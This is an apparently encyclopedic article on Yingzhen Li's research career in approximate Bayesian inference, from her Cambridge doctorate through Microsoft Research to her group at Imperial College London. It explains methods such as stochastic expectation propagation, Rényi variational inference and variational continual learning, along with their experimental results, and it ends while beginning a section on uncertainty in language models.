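# Yingzhen Li: a career in approximate inference, from Cambridge to Imperial College London

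## Doctoral training at Cambridge and the problem of approximate inference

Yingzhen Li is a machine learning researcher and associate professor in the Department of Computing at Imperial College London. She works on approximate inference, which means approximating probability distributions that are impossible to calculate exactly. Most of her work is aimed at uncertainty quantification, or estimating how much to trust a model's prediction.

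Li took her doctorate at the University of Cambridge under Richard E. Turner. Her thesis, *Approximate Inference: New Visions*, is dated 28 September 2017, though the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Yingzhen Li* page gives 2018 for the degree, perhaps the year the university conferred it. She then became a senior researcher at Microsoft Research Cambridge and moved to Imperial in 2021. According to Idle, in *DoC's research highlighted in AAAI 2023 New Faculty Highlights Program*, she was a lecturer there in 2023, when she gave a survey talk at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference. She was an associate professor by October 2025.

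### From mathematics to Turner's supervision

Li studied mathematics as an undergraduate in China. By her second year, data interested her more than abstract proofs, she recalled in China Daily's *Female scientist blends empathy and ethics in algorithms* (2025). Summer schools and data science competitions led to a doctoral place at Cambridge, where she joined the Machine Learning Group. She told China Daily that for nearly three years she was the only woman among 50 or 60 people. A Faculty for the Future fellowship from the Schlumberger Foundation supported her doctorate.

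By June 2015 she was publishing with Turner on approximate inference, the problem that occupied her whole doctorate. It starts from a rule of probability that can be written in one line.

### Bayes' rule and why it is hard to use

Bayesian statistics gives every unknown quantity in a model a probability distribution. Write θ for the unknowns and D for the data. Bayes' rule is then:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

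The prior, p(θ), expresses what one believed about θ before seeing any data. The likelihood, p(D | θ), measures how well a given θ accounts for the data. Their product, divided by p(D), is the posterior, the distribution over θ given the data. A wider posterior means that more uncertainty about θ remains.

The denominator, p(D), is hard to compute. Statisticians call it the evidence, and it is the average of the likelihood over every possible value of θ, weighted by the prior. A computer can calculate this by brute force for a model with two or three unknowns. In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a probability distribution instead of one fixed value, so θ includes all the weights. Even a small network with 13 inputs, one hidden layer of 50 units and a single output has 700 connection weights. Trying every combination of ten values per weight would take 10^700 evaluations, and because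 the network is nonlinear, no formula gives the average directly.

Variational inference gets around this by changing the question. Instead of computing the posterior, one picks a family of simple distributions, often Gaussians with no correlation between the unknowns, and looks for the member q(θ) closest to the posterior. "Closest" normally means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of log q(θ)/p(θ | D). That quantity contains the posterior, so at first sight nothing has improved. But the definitions rearrange into an identity:

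log p(D) = E_q[log p(θ, D)/q(θ)] + KL[q(θ) ‖ p(θ | D)]

Here E_q is an average over draws from q, and p(θ, D) is the likelihood times the prior, which is easy to evaluate. The left-hand side does not depend on q, so raising the first term on the right lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. A KL divergence is never negative, so the first term never exceeds log p(D), which is why it is called the variational lower bound. This replaces a sum that is impossible to compute with an optimisation problem, which neural-network software can handle very well.

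The best-fitting q tends to be too narrow, and so overconfident, because the KL divergence averages over q. This penalises q heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but hardly at all for missing places where the posterior has plenty. Much of Li's doctoral work was on ways to avoid this without giving up the convenience of optimisation.

### Stochastic expectation propagation

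One alternative already existed. Thomas Minka presented it in 2001, in *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (posted online in 2013). The posterior is proportional to the prior times one likelihood term per data point, and expectation propagation replaces each of those terms with a simple approximate factor, usually Gaussian. It refines the factors one at a time:

1. Divide the chosen factor out of the current approximation, leaving what researchers call the cavity distribution.
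2. Multiply the true likelihood of that data point back in.
3. Find the simple distribution with the same mean and variance as the result.
4. Read off the new factor and put it into the approximation.

Step 1 requires keeping every factor in memory. With N data points and D unknowns, Gaussian factors need storage proportional to N × D². An older shortcut, assumed density filtering, skips the division and stores only the overall approximation, so it counts the same data again on every pass and the variance shrinks towards zero.

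*Stochastic Expectation Propagation* (Li, Hernández-Lobato and Turner, 2015) kept the division step but removed the need to store a separate factor for each data point. It approximates the posterior as the prior times N copies of a single factor f, which represents the average effect of one data point. To process a point, the algorithm divides out one copy of f, multiplies in the true likelihood and matches moments as before. It then moves f a small step towards the result, typically 1/N of the way. This reduces storage to D², regardless of the size of the dataset.

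The memory savings were larger on larger datasets. On the largest regression dataset, with 515,345 points, Li and colleagues cut total memory from 67,838 MB to 2,731 MB, of which the dataset itself took up 1.9 GB. On a wine-quality dataset of 1,599 points, total memory fell only from 122 MB to 108 MB, because most of it was fixed software overhead.

The new method was generally accurate. In six small classification problems, it made about as many errors as assumed density filtering and full expectation propagation. The three methods differed in test log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives more probability to what actually happened, and so penalises misplaced confidence. On a dataset of crab measurements, assumed density filtering scored −0.242, the new method −0.125 and full expectation propagation −0.110. For Bayesian neural networks, the new method sometimes beat full expectation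 propagation, scoring 4.590 against 4.207 on a naval propulsion dataset. On the largest dataset, however, assumed density filtering did best, scoring −3.603 against about −3.92 for the other two. Li and colleagues pointed out that they had given it a near-optimal number of passes through the data, and that more passes generally made it worse.

A single averaged factor is a poor summary when data points have very different effects on the posterior. In a test of classifying handwritten digits as odd or even, the single-factor version did only slightly better than assumed density filtering, although its accuracy was still rising when training stopped. Using ten factors, one for each digit class, closed most of the gap to the full method, which used ten thousand. Li and colleagues' theoretical result, that the method reaches the same solutions as expectation propagation, was also limited to very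 large datasets and fairly restrictive conditions on the likelihood.

Two 2016 collaborations, both listed in the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Publications*, came out of the same line of work. Li and four colleagues used an approximate form of expectation propagation to train deep Gaussian processes on eleven regression datasets. These models are equivalent to neural networks with infinitely wide hidden layers. With five colleagues, she also developed black-box alpha, a method that needs only the likelihood function and its gradients. Adjusting a single parameter, alpha, moves the method between variational inference and something close to expectation propagation.

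### Rényi divergence variational inference

That number is the subject of the best-developed idea in the thesis period. An alpha-divergence is a member of a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are, indexed by alpha, and the KL divergence is one member. Several definitions exist. Li and Turner (2016), in *Rényi Divergence Variational Inference*, chose the one due to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi:

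D_α[q ‖ p] = 1/(α − 1) · log ∫ q(θ)^α p(θ)^(1−α) dθ

As α approaches 1 this becomes the KL divergence of ordinary variational inference. (In black-box alpha the numbering runs the other way, with variational inference near 0.) The reason for preferring Rényi's version is the logarithm in front of the integral. Put the posterior, p(θ, D)/p(D), in the place of p, and the unknown evidence comes out of the integral as a separate term, log p(D). Subtracting the divergence from log p(D) then cancels it and leaves something one can work with:

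L_α = 1/(1 − α) · log E_q[(p(θ, D)/q(θ))^(1−α)]

Li and Turner called this the variational Rényi bound. For any positive α, maximising it over q minimises the corresponding divergence, as in the standard method.

The bound never rises as α increases. At α = 1 it equals the standard lower bound, and as α falls to 0 it rises towards the log evidence. It equals the log evidence at α = 0 if q gives some probability to everything the posterior does, because the average of p(θ, D)/q(θ) under q is then the integral of p(θ, D), which is p(D). For negative α the bound is at or above the log evidence. In principle, a positive and a negative α could therefore give lower and upper bounds on the log evidence, a use that Li and Turner left to future work.

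A small example shows what α does to the reported uncertainty. Suppose the true posterior over two unknowns is Gaussian, each unknown has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Fit it with a Gaussian that allows no correlation. The fit gets the means right for every α. For the variances, the solution that Li and Turner derived for Bayesian linear regression reduces here to 0.19/ρ, where

ρ = [(2α − 1) + √(1 − 4α(1 − α) × 0.81)] / 2α

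At α = 1 the square root is 1, so ρ = 1 and the variance is 0.19. At α = 0.5 the first bracket is zero and ρ = √0.19, about 0.436, so the variance is also about 0.436. The last column below gives the true probability that an unknown falls inside the fit's 95% interval.

| α | Fitted variance (true value 1) | True probability inside the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| towards −∞ | 1.90 | 99% |
| towards 0 | 1.00 | 95% |
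| 0.5 | 0.44 | 80% |
| 1 (standard variational inference) | 0.19 | 61% |
| towards +∞ | 0.10 | 46% |

The value 0.19 is the variance that would remain in one unknown if the other were known. Standard variational inference gives this figure even though both are unknown. The last column shows calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches how often one is right, and the standard method is badly calibrated.

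#### Estimating the bound by sampling

For a neural network even L_α is out of reach, because the average over q has no formula. Li and Turner therefore drew K samples θ_1, …, θ_K from q and used

L̂_α,K = 1/(1 − α) · log [ (1/K) Σ_k (p(θ_k, D)/q(θ_k))^(1−α) ]

This estimate is biased because the expected logarithm of a sample average is not the logarithm of the true average. With one sample, the exponent and the factor in front cancel, so α disappears and the result is an estimate of the standard lower bound. More samples move the expected value steadily towards the true L_α, from below when α is under 1 and from above when it is over 1. The bias is therefore always towards ordinary variational inference. Anyone who wants the behaviour of α = 0.5 but can use only a few samples should probably set α below 0.5, as Li and Turner conjectured.

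When α is negative, the exact bound is an upper bound, so maximising it can raise its value without improving the fit. Because of the bias, the sampled version may still lie below the log evidence, and in that case a negative α can give a tighter estimate than α = 0. Li and Turner took α to negative infinity in a method they called VR-max, which learns at each step only from the sample with the largest ratio p/q.

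They also studied training on small batches of data. One way of approximating the bound gives stochastic expectation propagation and another gives black-box alpha, so methods with different starting points turned out to be closely related.

#### What the experiments found

Li and Turner trained Bayesian neural networks with one hidden layer on ten regression datasets, using five values of α. The table gives each setting's average rank from 1 (best) to 5, first on test log-likelihood and then on prediction error. The last two columns give the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) on two individual datasets.

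| α | Rank, log-likelihood | Rank, prediction error | Energy dataset | Naval dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 2.80 | 3.40 | 1.39 | −3.43 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.70 | 1.42 | −3.02 |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 3.20 | 1.40 | −3.58 |
| 1 (standard) | 3.20 | 2.40 | 0.77 | −6.49 |
| +∞ | 3.80 | 2.30 | 1.23 | −6.47 |

The ranks support the trend Li and Turner described, in which low values of α spread q out to cover the posterior and tend to give better uncertainty estimates, while high values concentrate it and tend to give better point predictions. They judged α = 0.5 good overall, but the individual scores make that judgement look generous. Against the standard method, α = 0.5 won on five of the ten datasets, never by more than 0.06, and tied on one. It lost on the other four, by 0.63 on the energy data and by 2.91 on the naval data, and the ranks don't show the size of these losses. A lower α completely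 corrects the uncertainty in the two-variable example, but in real networks, with sampling bias and a posterior of unknown shape, the gain was small and unreliable.

The second set of experiments used variational auto-encoders, which generate data such as images from hidden variables and use a second network to approximate the posterior over those variables. The aim here is a good model of the data, so a tighter bound on the evidence matters most, and the benefit was clearer. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with one layer of hidden variables and 50 samples, the ordinary auto-encoder reached a test log-likelihood of −86.35. The importance weighted auto-encoder, an existing method equivalent to α = 0, reached −84.80, and VR-max reached −84.81. On the harder OMNIGLOT characters, with two layers, the scores were −106.30, −103.25 and −103.72, in the same order.

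VR-max therefore roughly matched the best existing method but did not beat it. It was faster, taking 9.7 seconds per pass through a small set of face images on an ordinary processor, while the importance weighted version took 29.0. In that experiment, the most heavily weighted of the 50 samples carried more than 75% of the total weight, so ignoring the others lost little. The time saving was less significant on a single graphics processor.

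#### Choosing alpha

The best α differed between datasets, and Li and Turner had no rule for finding it. They suggested trying several values on held-out data and listed a proper guide for practitioners as future work.

Li returned to the question at Microsoft Research. In *Meta-Learning Divergences of Variational Inference*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) learned the divergence from a collection of related tasks. Their algorithm takes a fitting step on each task under the current α, scores the resulting approximations by a measure the user chooses, and then adjusts α in the direction that would have improved the score. In a test where the correct α was 0.5, it found 0.52, while a general-purpose search with a similar running time found 0.81. The method also outperformed standard variational inference on neural-network regression, image generation and recommendation. It needs similar tasks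 to learn from, which a recommender system with many groups of users has but a one-off scientific analysis usually lacks.

Matsumoto, Prada and colleagues (2026) were less encouraging. In *Surprisal-Rényi Free Energy*, they described the record of Rényi objectives in approximate inference as "mostly unsuccessful", whether the gradient estimates were biased or unbiased. They made the remark in passing while introducing a competing objective, but they cited two 2021 studies by Tomas Geffner and Justin Domke to support it. Their assessment also fits the mixed neural-network scores of 2016.

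Rényi divergence may still be useful in a smaller role, as an addition to the standard objective. In *Rényi-Regularized Flow-Based Variational Inference for Bayesian Calibration*, Adjim Ngarti, Arnaud and colleagues (2026) added a Rényi term that rewards the approximation for covering the range of the prior. They tested it on a posterior with two well-separated peaks. The standard method almost entirely missed one peak in four of its eight runs, compared with two of eight when the term was added. These are only small samples, however, and one overall measure of distance from the true posterior got worse, rising from 0.554 to 0.617. Adjim Ngarti and colleagues do not present the term as a general solution.

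### The thesis

Li opens the abstract of *Approximate Inference* by observing that machine learning was entering systems that affect people's lives, and that the ultimate purpose of those systems is to make decisions automatically. She argues that a predictive system therefore has to return an estimate of its confidence along with its answer. She calls Bayesian inference the "gold standard" for reasoning under uncertainty, but says the obstacle is computational, as approximate methods had yet to scale to large neural networks and to datasets the size of ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs.

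The first part of the thesis develops two algorithms inspired by expectation propagation and message passing. Li reports that both unify existing variational methods, give better-calibrated results for neural-network classifiers and generative models, and scale to hundreds of thousands of data points.

In the second part she questioned the requirement, shared by expectation propagation and the Rényi bound, that q have a density one can write down and evaluate. In practice this mostly means using a Gaussian, and an uncorrelated Gaussian cannot represent correlations whatever the value of α. Li proposed fitting approximations of arbitrary form instead, including ones that can be sampled from but have no formula for their density. She set out four ways of building such methods and pursued one in detail on Bayesian deep learning tasks. The Stein gradient estimator, which she and Turner published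 in 2018, grew out of this part.

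## From the end of the doctorate to Microsoft Research, 2017 to 2021

Li's thesis is dated September 2017, but she still listed Cambridge as her affiliation for a talk at University College London that December and on a July 2018 conference paper with Stephan Mandt of Disney Research. She then spent about two and a half years at Microsoft Research Cambridge before leaving for Imperial in 2021, so she probably joined Microsoft in late 2018 or early 2019.

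In 2017 and 2018 she mostly tried to make approximate posteriors more practical or more flexible. A later paper from her time at Microsoft proved that two of the most common kinds cannot represent a basic form of uncertainty.

### Dropout with alpha-divergences

The alpha-divergence methods of 2016 were awkward to use because they had to evaluate the density of q many times. In practice, this limited users to a Gaussian q and required them to rewrite a lot of code. In *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, Li and Gal (2017) adapted the methods to dropout, a technique that many engineers already used.

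Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Engineers normally switch all the units back on for prediction, but Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani had argued in 2016 that leaving dropout on gives an approximate posterior. Each random mask sets some of the trained weights to zero, so it amounts to one draw of θ from a distribution q. Running the same input through the network 100 times gives 100 predictions. Their average is the answer, and their spread indicates the uncertainty. On this view, ordinary dropout training is approximately variational inference, and it is overconfident for the same reason that variational inference is.

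Dropout draws new masks for every data point, and the existing alpha method would have had to evaluate every mask on every point in a batch. Li and Gal showed that for large datasets a simpler objective, to be minimised, is nearly equivalent:

KL[q(θ) ‖ p(θ)] − (1/α) Σ_n log E_q[p(y_n | x_n, θ)^α]

Here x_n and y_n are the input and correct output of example n. For dropout, the first term is roughly the usual penalty on large weights. Computing the second term takes only several passes through the network per example, so an engineer can keep the network and change a few lines of the loss function.

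The values of α follow the convention of black-box alpha, where α near 0 corresponds to variational inference. Suppose two masks give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With α near 0, the second term is the same as if both had given 0.3. The equivalent probability is 0.4 at α = 0.5 and 0.5, the plain average, at α = 1. A higher α therefore penalizes disagreement between masks less, and this disagreement appears as uncertainty.

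On standard regression datasets, non-zero values of α clearly improved test log-likelihood and left prediction error about the same. Classification results were less consistent. In a small fully connected network on MNIST digits, α = 0.5 did best and α near 0 did worst, but in a convolutional network, α near 0 beat α = 1 and roughly matched α = 0.5.

Li and Gal also tested whether the uncertainty could help detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to mislead a classifier. Their first attack shifted the pixels in the direction that most reduced the network's confidence in its top choice. An ordinary network gave confident wrong answers, even for a 7 that still looked like a 7. The dropout networks also made mistakes, but their uncertainty rose with the size of the alteration, so a user could have flagged the images. A second attack altered images of other digits in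 small steps to make the networks classify them as 0. After 40 steps the dropout networks were still fairly unsure, and when they became confident that an image was a 0, it looked much like one.

The first attack was a lenient test because lowering the top probability pushes a network towards uncertainty anyway. Li and Gal acknowledged that uncertainty may not rise under attacks that keep the altered image close to real data, and that the problem needed much more research.

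### Wild approximations and the Stein gradient estimator

Dropout gave users one more family of distributions. Li was also developing the free-form approximations from the second part of her thesis. In *Wild Variational Approximations*, Li and Liu called an approximation "wild" if it can be fitted by optimisation and averages under it are easy to compute, but its density is slow or impossible to evaluate. For example, one can feed random noise into a neural network and treat the output as a sample of θ. The resulting q can have several peaks and strong correlations.

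Li (2017) argued in her University College London talk *Wild approximate inference* that evaluating the density of q is mostly unnecessary, because predictions need only samples from q. Training is difficult without the density because the variational lower bound includes the entropy of q, which is the average of −log q(θ).

In *Gradient Estimators for Implicit Models*, Li and Turner (2017) got around this by estimating a gradient instead of the entropy. An optimiser uses only the gradient of its objective, and the entropy's gradient depends on q only through ∇log q(θ), the gradient of the log density at each sample. Other researchers trained a second network to approximate the objective and differentiated the result, but an approximation can closely match the objective's values and still have the wrong gradient.

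The estimator starts from Stein's identity, which follows from integration by parts. For almost any smooth function h, as long as q falls away fast enough at the extremes,

E_q[h(θ) ∇log q(θ)ᵀ + ∇h(θ)] = 0

If a single unknown θ has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², the gradient of its log density is −θ/σ², and choosing h(θ) = θ in the identity gives −σ²/σ² + 1 = 0. If σ² is unknown and only samples are available, but the gradient has the form aθ, the identity requires a to be −1 divided by the average of θ², which can be estimated from the samples.

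Li and Turner did the same without assuming a form for the gradient. They took h from a kernel k(θ_i, θ_j), a function that measures how similar two samples are, and looked for the gradients that come closest to satisfying the identity, with a small penalty on large values. The solution is

Ĝ = −(A + ηI)⁻¹ B

Row i of Ĝ is the estimated gradient at sample θ_i. A contains the similarities, A_ij = k(θ_i, θ_j), and row i of B is the sum over m of the gradient of k(θ_i, θ_m) with respect to θ_m. I is the identity matrix, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The right-hand side can be computed from the samples alone. Inverting the matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of samples, which is manageable for a few hundred.

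In one experiment, Li and Turner trained a neural network to produce posterior samples for other neural networks. They trained it on the crab measurements using a classifier with 20 hidden units, then applied it to four new datasets using a classifier with 50 hidden units and a different activation function. On test log-likelihood and classification error, the sampler equalled or slightly beat stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, an established sampling method that ran directly on each new dataset. Langevin dynamics came closer to the true posterior on one measure. Samplers trained with two older gradient estimators generally did worse, one of them much worse.

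Within months, Shi, Sun and Zhu (2018), in *A Spectral Approach to Gradient Estimation for Implicit Distributions*, criticised the estimator for lacking a theoretical guarantee, a good justification for the choice of h, and a principled way to estimate the gradient away from the samples. Li and Turner had offered two ways to estimate it there, but both treat a new point as if it came from q. Shi and colleagues proposed a successor, also based on Stein's identity, that estimates the gradient everywhere and has a bound on its error.

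The estimator may also have led to Li being invited to interview for a research job. She told China Daily that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, noticed a paper of hers on score matching in 2018, liked the style of her work, and wrote to her after a conference to invite her to interview. She declined, though she regarded the invitation as "a significant recognition". The article does not name the paper. It was probably the one on this estimator, which she and Turner presented in Vancouver in May 2018, since they describe the estimator as a generalisation of score matching, an older way of estimating the same gradient.

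### Variational continual learning

Li had a second paper at the Vancouver conference, on continual learning. A network that learns one task and then another tends to lose the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, started from the fact that Bayes' rule already describes how to learn in stages:

p(θ | D_1, …, D_t) ∝ p(θ | D_1, …, D_(t−1)) × p(D_t | θ)

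The posterior after the earlier tasks serves as the prior for the next one. Since the exact posterior is out of reach, the method uses the previous approximation, q_(t−1), in its place. For task t it looks for the q_t that maximises

E_(q_t)[log p(D_t | θ)] − KL[q_t ‖ q_(t−1)]

The KL term preserves what the network has learned. Nguyen and colleagues used uncorrelated Gaussians, for which moving the mean of a weight by δ adds δ²/2σ² to the KL term, where σ is the weight's standard deviation after the earlier tasks. Moving the mean by 0.1 adds 50 if σ is 0.01, but only 0.005 if σ is 1. Weights that the old data determined precisely therefore stay close to their old values, while the others can change to fit the new task.

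Each step adds some approximation error, and the errors can build up until the network forgets earlier tasks. Nguyen and colleagues added a small store of past examples, called a coreset. They left these examples out of the q that passes from task to task and applied them just before making predictions, which refreshes the network's memory without counting the same data twice.

They tested the method on three benchmarks. In permuted MNIST, each of ten tasks scrambles the pixels of the digit images in its own fixed way. In split MNIST, the network learns to distinguish five pairs of digits in turn, and in split notMNIST it does the same with letters. The three rival methods also penalise changes to important weights, but they have no full distribution over the weights. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks after training on the last one.

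| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split MNIST | Split notMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational continual learning | 90% | 97.0% | 92.0% |
| The same, with stored examples | 93% | 98.4% | 96% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 86% | 98.9% | 94% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 84% | 63.1% | 71% |
| Laplace propagation | 82% | 61.2% | 63% |

Variational continual learning clearly performed best on the first benchmark. On the other two, synaptic intelligence beat the version of variational continual learning that stored no examples. But synaptic intelligence requires users to tune the strength of its penalty, a setting the variational objective doesn't have.

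These benchmarks are easier than most real continual learning. The tasks have sharp boundaries, and in the split versions each pair has its own output layer, so the network never has to distinguish a 2 from an 8. The stored examples also weaken the claim that the method learns without old data. With 5,000 stored per task, accuracy on permuted MNIST rose to 95.5%, but this requires keeping 50,000 images by the tenth task. Nguyen and colleagues noted that a large enough store would give good performance by itself.

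*Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) reported much better results on permuted and split MNIST. It also described a pruning effect, in which part of the network goes unused, and attributed this to the uncorrelated Gaussian. Researchers have since produced many variants, including the generalised, natural-gradient and generative versions cited in *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning* (2024).

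### Disney Research

*Dr. Yingzhen Li*, a machine-made profile on ScholarLink, mentions an internship at Disney Research but gives no date. The profile is unreliable, since it calls Li "he" and lists her past jobs as current. However, Patent Leaderboard lists two Disney patents in her name, which supports the internship claim.

Li worked with Mandt, who was at Disney Research in Los Angeles, on generating video and audio. Their paper, *Disentangled Sequential Autoencoder* (Li and Mandt, 2018), presents a variational auto-encoder that separates what stays the same in a clip from what changes. One hidden variable covers the whole clip and represents features such as a character's clothes. Each frame also has a small variable for features such as pose. Because the frame variables are small, the unchanging content tends to end up in the shared variable, without any labels. Combining the shared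 variable from one clip with the frame variables from another makes the first clip's character perform the second character's movements.

To test this on cartoon characters, Li and Mandt kept the shared variable and drew new movements at random. According to a separate classifier, the hairstyle then differed from the original in 0.06% of cases and the skin colour in 4%. In speech recordings, identifying speakers from the shared variable gave an error rate of 4.8%, compared with 17.8% from the frame variables, so the shared variable held most of the information about the speaker. A rival model with an additional training objective did better, at 2.4%. The encoder in *DiffSDA* (2025), a diffusion model for sequences such as video and audio, is based on Li and Mandt's design.

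### Microsoft Research and the limits of common approximations

At Microsoft, Li worked closely with Cheng Zhang, a co-inventor on all four Microsoft patents that Patent Leaderboard lists for Li. The patents cover protection against manipulated inputs, interpretable neural networks, reinforcement learning and predicting the parameters of new models. Li's other co-inventors included Sebastian Tschiatschek, Sam Devlin and José Miguel Hernández-Lobato, with whom she had developed stochastic expectation propagation.

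She also continued to work with Turner's group in Cambridge. A model trained on two well-separated clusters of data should be confident near each cluster and less confident in the gap between them, where it has seen no data. Foong, Burt, Li and Turner (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that two common approximations, the uncorrelated Gaussian and dropout, cannot always represent this pattern in a network with one hidden layer.

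The reason lies in how the uncertainty of the weights turns into uncertainty about the output. For fixed first-layer weights, the variance of the output at input x is

Σ_i Var[w_i] ψ(a_i(x))² + Var[b]

Here w_i is the weight from hidden unit i to the output, a_i(x) is the input to that unit, b is a constant term, and ψ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each squared term is flat on one side and curves upwards on the other. Their sum also curves only upwards, so it cannot have a hump in the middle. Correlations between the output weights could add negative terms and allow a hump, but both approximations treat these weights as independent.

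If dropout leaves the inputs alone, this expression is the whole variance. The variance between two points then never exceeds the larger of the values at the two ends. With a Gaussian, the first-layer weights are uncertain as well, which loosens the limit. For a point r between p and q,

Var[f(r)] ≤ Var[f(p)] + Var[f(q)]

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it can be at most about 0.14 in the gap. Better training or a different prior cannot change this, because the limit applies to every distribution in the family. Nor does the limit come from Bayesian inference itself, since two close stand-ins for the exact posterior, a slow sampling method and the formula for an infinitely wide network, both gave markedly higher uncertainty in the gap.

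The Gaussian theorem covers only fully connected networks with one hidden layer and the activation function ψ, and only certain lines through the input space. The line must either pass through the origin or be perpendicular to a plane on which one input is zero, and r must be closer to the origin or plane than p and q are. In experiments, though, lines between random points behaved similarly.

The theorem doesn't apply to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, both approximations can come as close as one likes to any continuous mean and any continuous variance. (For dropout, this again requires that no inputs be dropped.) But training did not find these solutions. In the gap between two clusters, the trained networks often gave a standard deviation about ten times too small, and adding layers didn't help. Even when Foong and colleagues started a network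 close to a good solution, maximising the variational lower bound removed the extra uncertainty, so the objective was at least partly responsible.

They also measured how much this hurt predictions in practice, using the naval propulsion data, where α = 0.5 had done so badly in 2016. Each model started with five labelled points and selected 50 more, each time taking the point with the most uncertain prediction. The table compares each model's final prediction error with the error after choosing points at random. A model that always predicts the average would have an error of about 1.

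| Method | Hidden layers | Error, least certain points | Error, random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, infinitely wide network | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Uncorrelated Gaussian | 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Dropout | 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Exact inference, infinitely wide network | 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Uncorrelated Gaussian | 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing data points by their approximate uncertainty was much worse than choosing them at random. The Gaussian version selected no points from whole clusters near the centre of the data. With four layers, choosing by uncertainty was no longer harmful, but it had almost no benefit over random choice.

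Sebastian Farquhar, Lewis Smith and Gal had argued in 2020 that the uncorrelated Gaussian becomes less restrictive as networks get deeper. The two groups used different tests, so both may be right. Farquhar and colleagues looked at large classification benchmarks and the distribution of the weights. Foong and colleagues compared predictions with those of the exact posterior, mainly on small regression problems, and agreed that their result matters most when the data have few dimensions.

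The result applies to much of Li's earlier work. Stochastic expectation propagation, black-box alpha and Rényi divergence variational inference often use the uncorrelated Gaussian, and the 2016 regression tests used networks with one hidden layer. Changing alpha changes which uncorrelated Gaussian the training selects, but none of them can represent the missing uncertainty. Variational continual learning used the same Gaussian in networks with two or more hidden layers, which the theorem does not cover, though the experiments on deeper networks give some reason to doubt the uncertainties that the method passes from task to task. Wild approximations avoid this limit because they can represent correlated weights, which is probably the best argument for them.

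## The research group at Imperial College London since 2021

Li joined Imperial's Department of Computing in 2021 and was a lecturer until 1 September 2023, when the college promoted her to Senior Lecturer in Machine Learning. By October 2025 her title was associate professor. This was probably a change of title rather than a promotion, because she does not appear in Imperial College London's *Promotions* (2024) or on the college's lists for 2025 and 2026, and Horrell, in *Research, education and leadership*, describes "Associate Professor" as Imperial's new title for a senior lecturer.

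In October 2025 Li supervised 11 PhD students and two postdoctoral researchers, who came from China, Europe, South America and elsewhere, according to China Daily. One student, Carles Balsells Rodas, told the newspaper, "She gives you space to grow, but steps in when you struggle." Wenlong Chen, Zijing Ou, Jacob Si and Shavindra Jayasekera have also written papers with her. Her collaborators outside the group include Yixin Wang, a statistician at the University of Michigan, and Pedro Mediano, who works on neural computation at Imperial.

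Li and her co-authors had already shown that the usual simple distributions over a network's weights can badly misrepresent its uncertainty. Much of the group's work avoids such distributions, either by modelling uncertainty over a network's outputs instead or by using models whose likelihood can be calculated exactly.

### Early work on repair and calibration

One project from the group's first years still relied on a posterior over the weights. Its aim was to identify the training examples that had caused a network's mistakes and correct those mistakes without retraining the network from scratch. Li had worked on this problem in medical imaging with Ryutaro Tanno and nine others in 2021. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists the general version as *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022), by Tanno, Melanie Pradier, Aditya Nori and Li.

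The idea is to run continual learning backwards. Variational continual learning adds new data by multiplying the old posterior by a likelihood, so removing a set C of harmful examples means dividing by one:

p(θ | D without C) ∝ p(θ | D) / p(C | θ)

This is the same division that produces the cavity distribution in expectation propagation. To find the harmful examples, let F be some inputs that the network gets wrong, together with their correct answers. To a first approximation, Bayes' rule implies that removing a training example z raises the log probability of F by

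E_p(θ | D)[log p(z | θ)] − E_p(θ | D, F)[log p(z | θ)]

The score is positive if learning the correct answers would make the network fit z worse. If z is a mislabelled image and learning F would lower the probability of its wrong label from 0.8 to 0.2, its score is about 1.39, which makes it a suspect. An example whose probability rises from 0.8 to 0.85 scores −0.06. Both steps need a usable approximation to the posterior, and a poor one can lead to the wrong examples being suspected.

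Chen and Li moved the uncertainty to the outputs in *Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes* (2023). Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, process a sequence through attention, in which the output at each position is a weighted sum of vectors from all positions, with larger weights for more similar ones. A Gaussian process predicts in much the same way but also gives a variance. Chen and Li replaced the usual similarity measure in attention with one that a Gaussian process can use, so each attention layer returns a mean and a variance.

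An exact Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the sequence length, while ordinary attention takes time proportional to the square. For 1,000 positions, that is roughly a billion operations instead of a million. Sparse methods reduce the computation by summarising the process through a smaller set of points.

Li also worked on calibration methods that do not use a posterior distribution. With Hee Suk Yoon, Chang D. Yoo and colleagues, she developed a measure of miscalibration that can be minimised while training a network (2023), and a prompt-tuning method that improves the calibration of vision-language models (2024).

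### Uncertainty in language models

Through in-context learning, a large language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Asking the model how sure it is gives unreliable answers because language models tend to be overconfident. A single confidence figure also hides the practical difference between aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot reduce, and epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce. The next toss of a coin known to be fair has aleatoric uncertainty. If a coin instead has two identical faces but nobody knows which, the next toss is just as uncertain, but the uncertainty is epistemic because looking at the coin would remove it.

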